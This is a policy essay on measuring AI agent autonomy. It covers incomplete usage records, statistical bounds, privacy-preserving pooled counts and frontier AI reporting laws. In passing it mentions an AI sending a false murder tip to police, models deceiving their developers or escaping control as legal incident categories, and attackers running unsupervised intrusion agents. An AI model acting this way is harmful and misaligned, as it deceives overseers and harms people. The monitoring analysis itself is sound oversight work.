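A company's agents might do the same number of runs this year as last year but make 200 model requests per run instead of 100. Requests would then grow at the same rate as tokens did in the earlier calculation. Each run would still end in one pull request, and the agents would use the same tools as before.

A router would record 3.7 times as many tokens, because the total per run rises from 5.95 million to 21.9 million. GitHub would show the same number of pull requests, the tool registry would record no new downloads, and a business survey would still count one firm. Averaging these four results gives growth of about 70%, which doesn't match any actual change at the company. Runs there became twice as long, and supervision may or may not have changed.

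If all the sources rise together, as they did in 2026, that is good evidence that people are using agents more. It is weaker evidence that each agent works more independently, since an increase in the number of closely supervised agents would raise most of the same figures. To learn more from the combined sources, an analyst needs a statistical model of how the unit each source measures relates to runs.

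### Which hidden usage each source can reach

Apart from surveys and spending estimates, these sources detect only agents that use an outside service or interact with something public. If the agent that checks an accounting firm's invoices in the earlier example runs on Amazon Bedrock, uses tools its maker wrote and works in a private database, it adds nothing to the counts of router tokens, public tools, commits or declared web visits. The firm's payments may still matter more than anything included in those counts.

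*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how a business can search its own computers for agents that staff have installed without permission. A running agent often appears as a group of linked programs, made up of the agent, its MCP servers and the browsers or command lines they control. Its configuration files stay on the disk when it isn't running. The method works with any model, including a local one, but it requires access to the machines.

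The table shows which hidden usage the outside sources can cover, though they may not distinguish it from other usage. A pull request labelled "Claude Code" looks the same whether the model ran at Anthropic, on Bedrock or on the programmer's own computer, so a total from GitHub can include all three cases but can't separate them.

| Source and what it counts | ZDR customers | Cloud resale | Third-party scaffolds | Local models |
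|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model routers: tokens and requests | Metadata, if the customer uses a router | Not customers who buy directly from a cloud company | Yes, if the scaffold sends its requests through a router | No |
| Tool registries: tools and downloads | Public tools only; can't identify the customer's contract | Public tools only; can't identify the cloud | Public tools only; usually can't identify the scaffold | Public tools only; can't identify the model |
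| Public code: commits and pull requests | Labelled public work | Labelled public work | Labelled public work, if the scaffold adds labels | Labelled public work |
| Web traffic: page requests | Only bots that identify themselves | Only bots that identify themselves | Few, because many requests come from the user's own computer | Few, for the same reason |
| Surveys: firms or practitioners | Yes, if the survey asks and the respondent knows | Yes, but users of embedded products may not know | Yes, if the survey asks about agents | Yes, if the survey asks |
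| Spending estimates: dollars | Included in the total | Included in the total | Paid products and model use | At most hardware and electricity |

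## How far incomplete records can show a trend

All of these sources are incomplete, and how much that matters depends on the question. Suppose a regulator is interested in highly autonomous runs, in which an agent works for at least ten minutes without a person directing it or approving its actions. Records of 60% of all runs give a wide range for the fraction that are highly autonomous, may not show whether that fraction is rising, and give only a minimum for how long the longest runs last.

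### Runs, hours, tokens or firms

Even complete records can show different trends, depending on what one counts. For example, ten firms might each have 100 agent runs a year. At nine of them, a person supervises every run, and each run lasts six minutes and uses 100,000 tokens. The tenth is a software company whose runs are all highly autonomous, each lasting three hours and using 6 million tokens.

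The next year, the software company switches to a faster model, so its runs take half as long but use as many tokens as before. Four of the other firms let an agent work alone in five of their 100 runs, and each of those five runs takes 12 minutes and uses 200,000 tokens.

| Unit | Highly autonomous share, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10% | 12% |
| Hours of agent work | 77% | 64% |
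| Tokens | 87% | 87% |
| Firms with at least one such run | 10% | 50% |

All four rows are correct. The share of firms shows how widely the practice has spread, while the share of hours shows how much of the agents' working time is unsupervised. Someone who didn't specify the measure could write a headline that autonomous use is up, or that it is down, using the same ten firms.

How much is missing also depends on the unit used to measure usage. If the developer can't see the software company's records, it still has records of 90% of the first year's runs, but only 23% of the hours and 13% of the tokens.

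A similar problem affects real data. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that coding made up a growing share of its API traffic. Claude Code splits coding work into smaller requests, and Anthropic's method labels each as a separate task. The growth was therefore spread over many categories, and the share of traffic in the ten most common tasks stayed roughly flat.

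Counting tokens gives extra weight to autonomous work. In its June edition, Anthropic found that the kinds of output for which chat and Cowork users delegated more also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68.

### Bounds on the level

Economists use a method called partial identification to narrow a quantity to a range when missing data keep them from finding its exact value. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) dates the formal analysis of this method to a paper he published in 1989.

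Let *v* be the visible share of runs, *m* the highly autonomous fraction of the visible runs, and *h* the same fraction of the hidden ones. The true fraction *t* is then

*t* = *vm* + (1 − *v*)*h*.

The records contain nothing about *h*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two values gives

*vm* ≤ *t* ≤ *vm* + (1 − *v*).

If 60% of runs are visible (*v* = 0.6) and 30% of those are highly autonomous (*m* = 0.30), the true fraction of highly autonomous runs is between 0.18 and 0.58. Out of every 100 runs, 18 are visible and highly autonomous, and anywhere from none to all of the 40 hidden runs could be highly autonomous too. The width of the range always equals the hidden share.

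A larger sample doesn't narrow this range, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) emphasise in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, so random sampling error moves its 73% figure for human involvement by less than 0.1 percentage points. But if 10% of all tool calls were outside the traffic that Anthropic sampled, the range for all tool calls would be 10 points wide.

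The range of values consistent with incomplete records can be so wide that it is almost useless. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, based on the poll alone, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

The statistician William Cochran had raised this objection by 1977. He helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954 but later considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. Researchers more often assume that the missing data resemble the data they have. In the example above, this assumption would replace the range of 0.18 to 0.58 with the single value 0.30.

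Manski replies that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible. His argument is persuasive for agents, because customers choose zero retention, cloud platforms and local models for reasons that may also affect how they supervise their agents. The wide range is also more useful than Cochran suggests, because the developer could safely announce that at least 18% of runs are highly autonomous, whatever the hidden users are doing.

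However, the developer needs to know *v* to calculate the range, and nobody has measured it in runs. In the earlier example, clouds with 48% of the revenue could account for as many as 73% of runs. The developer's visible share, *v*, could then be as low as 27%, even if nothing else were hidden. With *m* still at 0.30, the range would widen to between 0.08 and 0.81.

### When a rise is certain

Suppose that a year later the visible share has fallen to 0.5 and the highly autonomous fraction of visible runs has risen to 0.36. The new range is 0.18 to 0.68. The true fraction could have risen from 0.18 to 0.68 or fallen from 0.58 to 0.18, so the records don't show whether it rose or fell.

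To learn more, the analyst has to assume something about hidden use. Dominitz and Manski discuss "bounded-variation" assumptions, which limit how much the missing data can differ from the observed data. If the hidden fraction is within *d* of the visible one, the true fraction is within (1 − *v*)*d* of *m*. That gives 0.30 ± 0.4*d* in the first year and 0.36 ± 0.5*d* in the second. A rise is certain only if the lowest value for the second year is above the highest value for the first:

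0.36 − 0.5*d* > 0.30 + 0.4*d*, so *d* < 0.06 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.067.

Hidden and visible use would have to differ by less than about 6.7 percentage points in both years. This is hard to believe without evidence, because groups within Anthropic's records differ by much more. For example, new and experienced Claude Code users differed by about 20 points in their use of full automatic approval.

An analyst could instead assume that the gap between hidden and visible use stays about the same, however large it is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* takes this approach further: *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes limits on how much a quantity can vary over time, between groups, or in the difference between groups' changes. If the gap *g* (the hidden fraction minus the visible one) is constant, the true fraction changes by

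(0.36 + 0.5*g*) − (0.30 + 0.4*g*) = 0.06 + 0.1*g*.

The hidden fraction can't be negative, so *g* is at least −0.30 and the true fraction must have risen by at least three points. A rise is still certain if the gap changes by less than six points from one year to the next.

This assumption is easier to defend, because a bank that supervised its agents closely last year will probably do so this year. But it can fail badly if the customers missing from the records change in the second year.

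Evidence about hidden customers would be better than either assumption. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest combining election results with follow-up studies of people who didn't respond. Agent usage has no equivalent of an election, but a developer could ask a random sample of its hidden customers to classify their own runs. This would depend on the sampled customers agreeing to take part. If their answers established the fraction among hidden runs to within five points, and 40% of all runs were hidden, the hidden runs would add an uncertainty of only two points to the overall fraction, compared with a range 40 points wide without the sample.

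### The longest runs

Missing records are an even greater problem for extreme cases. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) gives bounds for percentiles. If 60% of runs are visible, the median length of all runs is between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the visible runs. The 99.9th percentile has a minimum but no useful maximum. Only one run in 1,000 is longer than that percentile, and 400 of every 1,000 are hidden, so the hidden runs could include many longer than any visible one. The visible runs can set a maximum only if they make up at least 99.9% of all runs.

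The minimum is the visible percentile at

1 − 0.001 ÷ *v*.

This is the 99.83rd percentile for *v* = 0.6, but only the 99th for *v* = 0.1. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, while almost every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level. If Claude Code produced less than a tenth of all agent turns worldwide, the minimum for all agents would come from those level percentiles. We could then infer almost nothing about the 99.9th percentile for agents in general from the rise in Claude Code's longest turns.

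Partial records are much better at showing that something has happened than that it has never happened. One reliable log is enough to establish that an agent worked alone for ten hours, but showing that no agent has ever worked alone for twenty hours would require complete records.

### When usage moves out of view

So far, the visible runs have been a fair record of what the visible customers were doing. But the visible fraction can also change when customers move between channels. Suppose 60 of 100 runs are visible. Ten highly autonomous runs then move out of view, perhaps because a customer switches to a cloud platform.

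| | Visible runs | Hidden runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 18 of 60 highly autonomous (30%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Ten highly autonomous runs move | 8 of 50 (16%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Ten mixed runs move instead | 14 of 50 (28%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Although everyone was using agents exactly as before, the developer would report that the highly autonomous fraction had nearly halved, while someone with the hidden records would report that it had risen from 50% to 60%.

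In the last row, four of the ten runs that move are highly autonomous, and the highly autonomous fraction falls in both groups even though the overall fraction is still 38%. Both fall because the runs that move are more autonomous than the visible average but less autonomous than the hidden average. If the ten runs moved back, both fractions would rise. Two observers, each seeing one group, could then truthfully report that agents were becoming more autonomous even though only the contracts had changed.

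A change in contract terms can make many customers' usage visible or hidden at once. Anthropic's storage rule of June 2026 may have made usage visible, and its partial reversal in September may have hidden it again. A graph that spans those dates compares different groups of customers, so a jump or fall may not reflect any change in autonomy.

One remedy is to follow only customers who are visible throughout. In the first migration example, eight of the 50 runs that stay visible are highly autonomous both before and after the move, so the fraction stays at 16% and the false decline disappears. But this method leaves out the customers who move, and they may be changing their habits fastest. A developer should therefore also publish the share of usage it can see and the dates its terms changed.

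Anthropic has observed a migration of this kind between its own products. According to its March edition, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% on its API since August 2025 and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. The average US wage for the kinds of work people did on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90 between November and February, partly because coding had moved. Anthropic could identify the cause because it had records from both places. If the coding had moved to Amazon Bedrock instead, its records would have shown the decline on Claude.ai but no matching rise.

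A change in method can also look like a trend. Earlier editions of the index each sampled a single week, while the June edition sampled continuously. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Someone who compared only those two weeks could mistake the effect of a school holiday for a lasting change.

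### Pooling counts

The migration problem would disappear if everyone who held records reported counts that an independent body could add up. In the example, the developer would first report 60 runs, 18 of them highly autonomous, and the holders of the hidden records would report 40, with 20 highly autonomous. After the move, the developer would report 50 runs with 8 highly autonomous, and the other holders would report 50 with 30. The total would be 100 runs with 38 highly autonomous both times. If they reported only percentages, the body would also need to know how many runs each percentage covered.

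A customer could avoid sharing prompts by running a standard classifier on its own servers or in the cloud account where it already keeps its logs. The classifier would label each run, and only the number of runs with each label would leave the customer's systems.

Anthropic's Clio system shows that a model can do this kind of classification cheaply. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a way to study conversations without having people read them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

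In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered their known categories with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Long agent runs would cost more to analyze. Judging who directed a run is also harder than identifying a topic, so a classifier for autonomy would need its own tests.

Clio's minimum group sizes reduce the risk of exposing a customer but don't eliminate it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. Similarly, a body might publish figures only for groups of at least 50 firms. One table might show 4,120 highly autonomous runs at 51 banks, and another might show 4,000 at the 50 of them that use a cloud platform. Anyone who knows which bank doesn't use one could subtract one figure from the other and learn that it had 120 such runs.

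Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that an attacker can also add invented participants to a small group until it passes the minimum size.

### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy adds random noise to guarantee a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. Under the standard definition, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

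One run changes a count by at most 1. To hide a run's effect, a firm can add to the count a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1/ε. A scale of 1 gives an ε of 1, so one run can change the probability of any published count by a factor of at most about 2.7.

Suppose 500 firms each add Laplace noise of scale 1 before they report. Laplace noise of scale *b* has a variance of 2*b*², so each firm's noise has a variance of 2. Variances of independent numbers add up, so the combined noise has a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. If the firms had 50,000 runs in total, 19,000 of them highly autonomous, an error of 32 would change the highly autonomous share by less than 0.1 percentage points, which would hardly affect the trend.

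But it protects only one run at a time. A firm with 3,000 highly autonomous runs would report a number very close to 3,000. Nobody could tell whether a particular run was among them, but a competitor who obtained the report would learn how heavily the firm relied on autonomous agents.

Protecting a whole firm requires a limit on how much each firm can add to the total. If the limit is 1,000 runs, each firm's count needs noise of scale 1,000, and the standard deviation of the total rises to about 31,600, which is more than the 19,000 runs the survey is meant to count.

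The limit also distorts the total, because the firm with 3,000 highly autonomous runs can contribute only 1,000 of them. A lower limit would reduce the noise but leave out more runs from the heaviest users, who matter most here. Google's system uses part of the data to choose a limit automatically, at about the 83rd percentile of contributions. A few firms probably account for much of the world's agent usage, so a similar limit could leave a large part of it uncounted.

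Regular reports make it harder to protect a firm's privacy, because each run usually appears in only one monthly report but the firm appears in all of them. Twelve monthly reports, each with an ε of 1 for the firm, can have a combined ε of 12, which is a much weaker guarantee.

### Counting inside secure hardware

Adding the noise once, after combining the counts, would make the total far more accurate. A single draw of scale 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 instead of 32. With protection for whole firms, the standard deviation would be about 1,400 instead of 31,600, or roughly 7% of the 19,000 runs. But somebody would normally have to hold every firm's exact count before adding the noise.

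Secure hardware can remove the need to trust that person. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that Google uses to study its Recorder app on Pixel phones. If a phone's owner has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some of its transcripts and uploads them. A separate program releases the decryption keys only to approved software, and both run in secure hardware. There, a small AI model sorts each transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The system counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to the counts and releases only the noisy totals to Google.

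Outsiders can check that the system runs the published code. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent all leaks, since the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to run can reveal something about the data.

Firms that run agents could classify runs on their own systems without uploading any text. They would send encrypted counts to secure hardware, which would combine the counts and add the noise.

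Cryptography can also reduce reliance on the hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines secure hardware with a method that reveals only totals. In a simple version, each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Each report looks random by itself, but the secret numbers cancel out in the total.

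Descriptions of how people use agents are harder to protect than counts. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to give Clio's written summaries a formal privacy guarantee. A year later, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presented a system that provides this guarantee by applying differential privacy to the grouping of conversations and to the keywords from which a model writes each summary.

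### What pooled counts would still miss

None of these methods prevents double counting. Suppose 100 runs include ten highly autonomous ones, and each of those ten uses models from three providers, like the payroll run described earlier. If every provider reports its part as a separate highly autonomous run, the pool will contain 120 runs, 30 of them highly autonomous, and the highly autonomous share will appear to be 25% instead of 10%. If each provider's part looks too short to qualify, the share will appear to be zero. A shared run identifier would let the secure hardware remove duplicates, but only if scaffolds sent the same identifier to every provider.

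Firms also need to agree on what they are counting. In Anthropic's March edition, two reasonable measures pointed in different directions. Conversations on Claude.ai became slightly more collaborative between November and February, but users also gave Claude more autonomy on average. A standard classifier would help, but whenever a better one replaced it, the pool would have to run both versions on the same month's data to separate a change in the classifier from a change in how people used agents.

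Secure hardware can prove which program processed a report, but not that the report was accurate. A firm could leave out its riskiest runs or invent supervised ones. Limiting each firm's contribution reduces the damage one false report can do. The firm's model provider could also compare the report with its billing records. A firm that reports ten runs but pays for millions of requests would need to explain the difference. This comparison would expose large omissions more reliably than small ones.

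Firms can also refuse to take part, in which case their runs become the hidden share and the original bounds apply again. Suppose the highly autonomous fraction among participants rises from 0.30 to 0.36 while their share of all runs stays constant. Without any assumption about the firms that refuse, a rise is certain only if

0.36*v* > 0.30*v* + (1 − *v*), so *v* > 1 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 0.943.

If firms with just 6% of all runs stayed out of the pool, the direction of the trend could be in doubt. In a pool limited to Claude, one firm's refusal might be enough. Two of Anthropic's customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, and either could have been large enough if its share of runs was at least half its share of revenue.

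## Could reporting by developers alone ever be enough?

A firm can decline to join a voluntary pool more easily than it can ignore a law. By the end of 2026, the laws on advanced AI place most reporting duties on the companies that train the models. This comes close to developer-based monitoring, in which public knowledge of AI use depends on what model developers record and report.

### What the law requires

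California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three apply to "frontier developers", which California's law, SB 53, defines as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 is unusual because it regulates model developers rather than the businesses that deploy models (MultiState, 2025).

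The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
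| Published report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Confidential summaries of risk from the developer's internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
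| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Statistics on usage or autonomy | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The effective dates for New York and Illinois come from the New York State Senate and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The report on each new model has to include the model's "intended uses", but the developer publishes it before or at release. Nobody outside the company has used the model much by then, so the report can't show what customers went on to do. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and model reports. Those rules don't require usage figures, so the auditor has none to check.

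These laws address autonomy mainly when it is part of a disaster. One kind of catastrophic risk is a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Other critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify, and neither would successful unsupervised runs, however many there were.

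New York's law might allow the state to require usage statistics from developers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years containing "all the information required" by a new office in the state's financial regulator. The items the law then lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could argue that usage figures are a different kind of information. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report, in which it may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

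### Open weights, clouds and deployers

The three state laws don't exempt open-weight models. They define deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, so a developer that releases the weights of a frontier model has to publish a report on it too. But the developer has no duty to find out who downloads the model or what they do with it.

Many open-weight models may fall below the threshold anyway. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens:

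10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion.

Developers of large open-weight models have usually reported training on tens of trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total and could make up some of the difference. Even so, the world's strongest open-weight model may still be outside all three laws. California's legislature anticipated this when it acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day need further legislation.

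Cloud companies that host another firm's model, scaffold makers and banks that run agents have no duties for the model because they didn't train it. The developer must report critical incidents involving its model wherever they happen, including on Amazon Bedrock. But the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect it. A developer with no records from Bedrock may never learn of one. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, so a cloud company or customer could volunteer what it knows.

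The EU AI Act extends duties beyond model developers. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop's *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* cites its requirements for companies to report metrics on products already in use (Article 72) and to document serious incidents (Article 73). These articles cover high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and apply to the system's provider, which may not have trained the model inside it. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires businesses that deploy high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

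For general-purpose models, the Act places its main duties on developers. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach the EU threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Developers of such models have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if the weights are open. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply, including by monitoring models after release. Neither the Act nor the code establishes a standard public statistic on how independently agents work.

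### The argument against relying on developers

The case that developers' reports could never give a full picture has four premises:

1. A full picture of how autonomous agents are becoming requires evidence on all significant deployments.
2. Developer-based monitoring can report only what developers hold.
3. Developers don't hold the records of a large and changing share of usage.
4. Nobody can assume that this share resembles the rest.

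Therefore developer-based monitoring can't give a full picture.

The last premise is needed because developers could otherwise extrapolate. If hidden customers supervised their agents the same way visible customers do, a developer could estimate how all customers supervise their agents from the ones it can see, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from 1,000 people.

### Does every deployment need to be counted?

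Public health agencies track influenza through regular reports from a fixed group of clinics, without testing everyone with symptoms. A rise in those reports is usually enough to act on. A regulator could treat developers' records as a similar sentinel sample.

Whether developers' reports are enough depends on the decision they inform. A financial regulator deciding whether to ask banks about agents that make payments needs only good evidence that banks have started using them, and one developer's records can provide that. A regulator checking whether banks comply with a rule requiring human approval for large payments needs evidence from banks that use agents through every channel. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that visibility can help in judging whether a strategy for governing agents is working. That is hard to judge from a sample that excludes many of the firms the strategy is supposed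 to affect.

The sentinel objection does show that the first premise is too strong. Suppose 30% of all runs are highly autonomous. A random sample of 2,000 runs drawn from across all channels would normally estimate that share to within about two percentage points, while complete records of the 60% of runs that one group of developers can see would leave a range 40 points wide. A regulator doesn't need to count every run, but it needs some chance of sampling any significant deployment.

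Drawing such a sample requires a list of all runs, or at least of all the firms that run agents, and no developer has one. Health agencies can also check data from their clinics against hospital admissions and deaths, but no comparable total exists for agents. The first premise should therefore require evidence from every significant channel, not every deployment. The argument still works with this weaker premise, because developers have no usable evidence on autonomy from some channels.

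Samples also often miss rare events. If one run in 10,000 does something dangerous, a random sample of 2,000 runs has only an 18% chance of including at least one such run (1 − 0.9999^2000). Incident reports have to cover the cases that samples miss, and those reports depend on somebody noticing what happened.

### Could developers be made to hold more?

How much usage stays hidden depends partly on policy, since developers choose their retention terms and a legislature could require different ones. For example, Anthropic's storage rule of June 2026 removed much of the obstacle described in the second and third premises for the models it covered.

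Anthropic soon dropped its data retention requirement because customers resisted it. One obstacle for banks, health providers and law firms was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

A law could succeed where a contract failed because it would bind both Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas customers who disliked Anthropic's contract terms could go to OpenAI. But a law wouldn't remove every legal conflict. The GDPR allows a company to store personal data to meet a legal obligation only if EU or member state law imposes that obligation. A California or New York rule wouldn't give a German hospital that justification.

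Customers could also move to models that no provider runs. Suppose developers can analyse 60 of every 100 runs, zero-retention contracts and cloud resale hide 25, and the other 15 use local models. A new law then requires developers and clouds to keep everything and hand it over for analysis. If ten of the 25 newly exposed runs move to local models, developers can analyse 75 runs, up from 60. But local runs rise from 15 to 25, and the added runs come from the customers who most wanted to avoid being recorded. The improvement would be smaller if customers whose runs were already visible also left, and enough departures could reverse it.

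More storage also wouldn't supply information that developers never receive. The scaffold's maker would have to send session identifiers and approval records as well.

Developers could also report statistics on text they don't hold. The software behind Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could count highly autonomous runs in the customer's own storage and send only the total to Anthropic. But Amazon and Google run that software on their own platforms, so a law requiring Anthropic to report those totals would in practice require Amazon and Google to compute them.

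So the second premise is true almost by definition, and attempts to get around it tend to involve other companies. The third premise is well supported for Anthropic, which gets nearly half of its revenue through clouds and changed its terms twice in 2026. It is less certain for the industry as a whole, because nobody has published what share of any developer's runs is hidden.

### Does new autonomy appear at the frontier first?

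A defender of developer-based monitoring can argue that the usage developers don't see, though extensive, would reveal little new. A handful of companies make the most capable models, so the first agents able to work alone for a week will probably run on one of those models. Customers with zero-retention contracts use the same models. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, similarly argues that companies that serve models to users probably account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, partly because only they offered the most capable models. Open-weight models still trail by several months, so developers' records should provide some warning of what local agents will soon be able to do.

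This is a good reason to watch the frontier developers closely, but it concerns only capability, and autonomy also depends on how much freedom people give an agent. Anthropic's figures suggest that people don't always give that freedom to agents doing the most advanced work. In its February study, one of the most autonomous groups of tool calls checked whether computer systems were healthy, a job that a much smaller model could probably do. A company that runs a cheap local model to monitor its servers every night might remove human approval long before anyone trusts a frontier model to run a research project.

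Some kinds of autonomy may appear first outside developers' view because developers forbid them. An attacker who wants an agent to keep breaking into networks without supervision has good reason to accept a weaker model for the sake of privacy and control. A developer's records could show what the attacker's model will be able to do in six months, but not that the attacker has begun using an agent this way.

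Customers with zero-retention contracts use the same models as everyone else, but perhaps in different ways. They include both cautious banks and makers of very autonomous products, so it isn't clear whether counting them would raise or lower the average.

The fourth premise is therefore sound as a warning against assuming that the hidden share of usage is typical. A survey of the customers whose usage is hidden could still show that it is typical, but that evidence would come from customers, so reporting by developers alone would still not be enough.

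### Incomplete does not mean useless

The argument succeeds once its first premise is weakened, but its conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Developers' records are still worth collecting, even though they miss some usage. They can show that agents have reached a certain level of independence, describe supervision in the developers' own products and reveal some incidents early.

Existing laws don't collect most of this information. For example, the documents that California's SB 53 requires don't include the fraction of Claude Code sessions that run on automatic approval, a figure that Anthropic calculated and published voluntarily. A company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the numbers become embarrassing. The largest short-term improvement may be to require developers to publish the statistics they can already compute, on a regular schedule and with fixed definitions.

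Stein and colleagues list data that governments could start requesting, including the total volume of model use, use by industry and region, and the degree of tool use in applications. They suggest tool use as a sign of an AI system's potential to operate autonomously. It is only a rough sign, because a person may be watching every click an agent makes in a web browser. Where the developer also makes the scaffold, a count of runs by length and approval setting would be a better measure.

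A partial figure becomes harmful when people treat it as complete. If heavy users moved to a cloud platform and the developer then reported less autonomy, a legislature could relax its rules just as risks were growing. Any required statistic should therefore come with a list of the products, contracts and platforms it covers.

### Extending the duty to other companies

Getting the rest of the data means asking the companies that do hold the records. In Stein and colleagues' rough division, the companies that host models can usually report volumes, while the makers of applications know more about how people use them.

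| Who would report | What it could count | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies and hosting firms | Requests, tokens and tool use for all the models they host | Most approvals, and work done on other providers' models | A few firms would analyse data from much of the economy |
| Scaffold makers | Whole runs, their length and the approval settings | Users who turn telemetry off, and firms that write their own scaffolds | Makers would have to collect records that now stay with customers |
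| Businesses that run agents | Runs on any model, including local ones, and later review by staff | Agents that staff have installed without permission | Paperwork, and the risk of revealing business secrets |

Cloud providers and large hosting firms are the most practical place to start because there are few of them, they already have the metadata for billing, and one report could cover many developers' models. But so few firms dominate the market that, Chan and colleagues warn, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Governments could misuse the information, and companies with weak security could lose it to attackers.

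The privacy case becomes stronger as people give agents more to do. Someone's agent may read their email, pay their bills and book their medical appointments. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many activities, information about agents may be practically the same as information about the people who use them. It may also be easier to collect, because one company handles all of it. A state that could never place an observer in every office might get nearly the same information by asking for agent logs.

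A sensible law would therefore require counts without requiring anyone to store more text. Chan and colleagues distinguish monitoring an agent as it works from keeping logs of what it did, and only logs leave a copy that someone could steal. A cloud company could classify requests as they pass through and discard the text at once. But a customer that chose the company because it doesn't analyse prompts would have to accept software that does, and a government could later expand the list of things to count.

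Businesses that have accepted automated monitoring have usually insisted on keeping control of the text. Omar Santos, an engineer at the network company Cisco whom Pogorelec quotes, considers this control critical to wider adoption of advanced AI by security-sensitive organisations. OpenAI says that mandatory retention can conflict with promises its customers have made to the people they serve. Cisco is a customer and OpenAI sells the service, so neither is a neutral advocate for privacy, but their objection would apply equally to a regulator's database of prompts.

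Scaffold makers could provide the best data on autonomy, but they are harder to regulate. A duty to report usage could work for Cursor, which is a company with customers and lawyers. For OpenClaw, it would require the developers to add tracking to open-source software that people run themselves, and anyone who objected could remove the tracking code and share the changed version. Requiring scaffolds to offer a standard, user-controlled export of runs and approvals would cause less harm and might cover nearly as much commercial use.

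Supporters of open models have reason to worry about broad duties as well. A university lab that hosts a model for its students, or a volunteer who publishes an adapted version, can't afford a compliance department. If the rules treated them like Amazon, some would stop, and the large companies would face less competition. Clem Delangue argues that open models help defenders stop attacks, and a rule that discouraged small hosts would make those models harder to get.

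Thresholds can limit the burden of reporting. The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. In American commodity markets, traders above a certain size must give the regulator identifiable information so that it can combine their positions across brokers. Agent use seems similarly concentrated, at least among Cursor's users. A volume threshold could therefore cover most agent work with few reports, but it would miss a small firm that put one agent in charge of something dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest basing the duties on the activity's risk, so a laboratory that handles pathogens might have to report even if it runs few agents.

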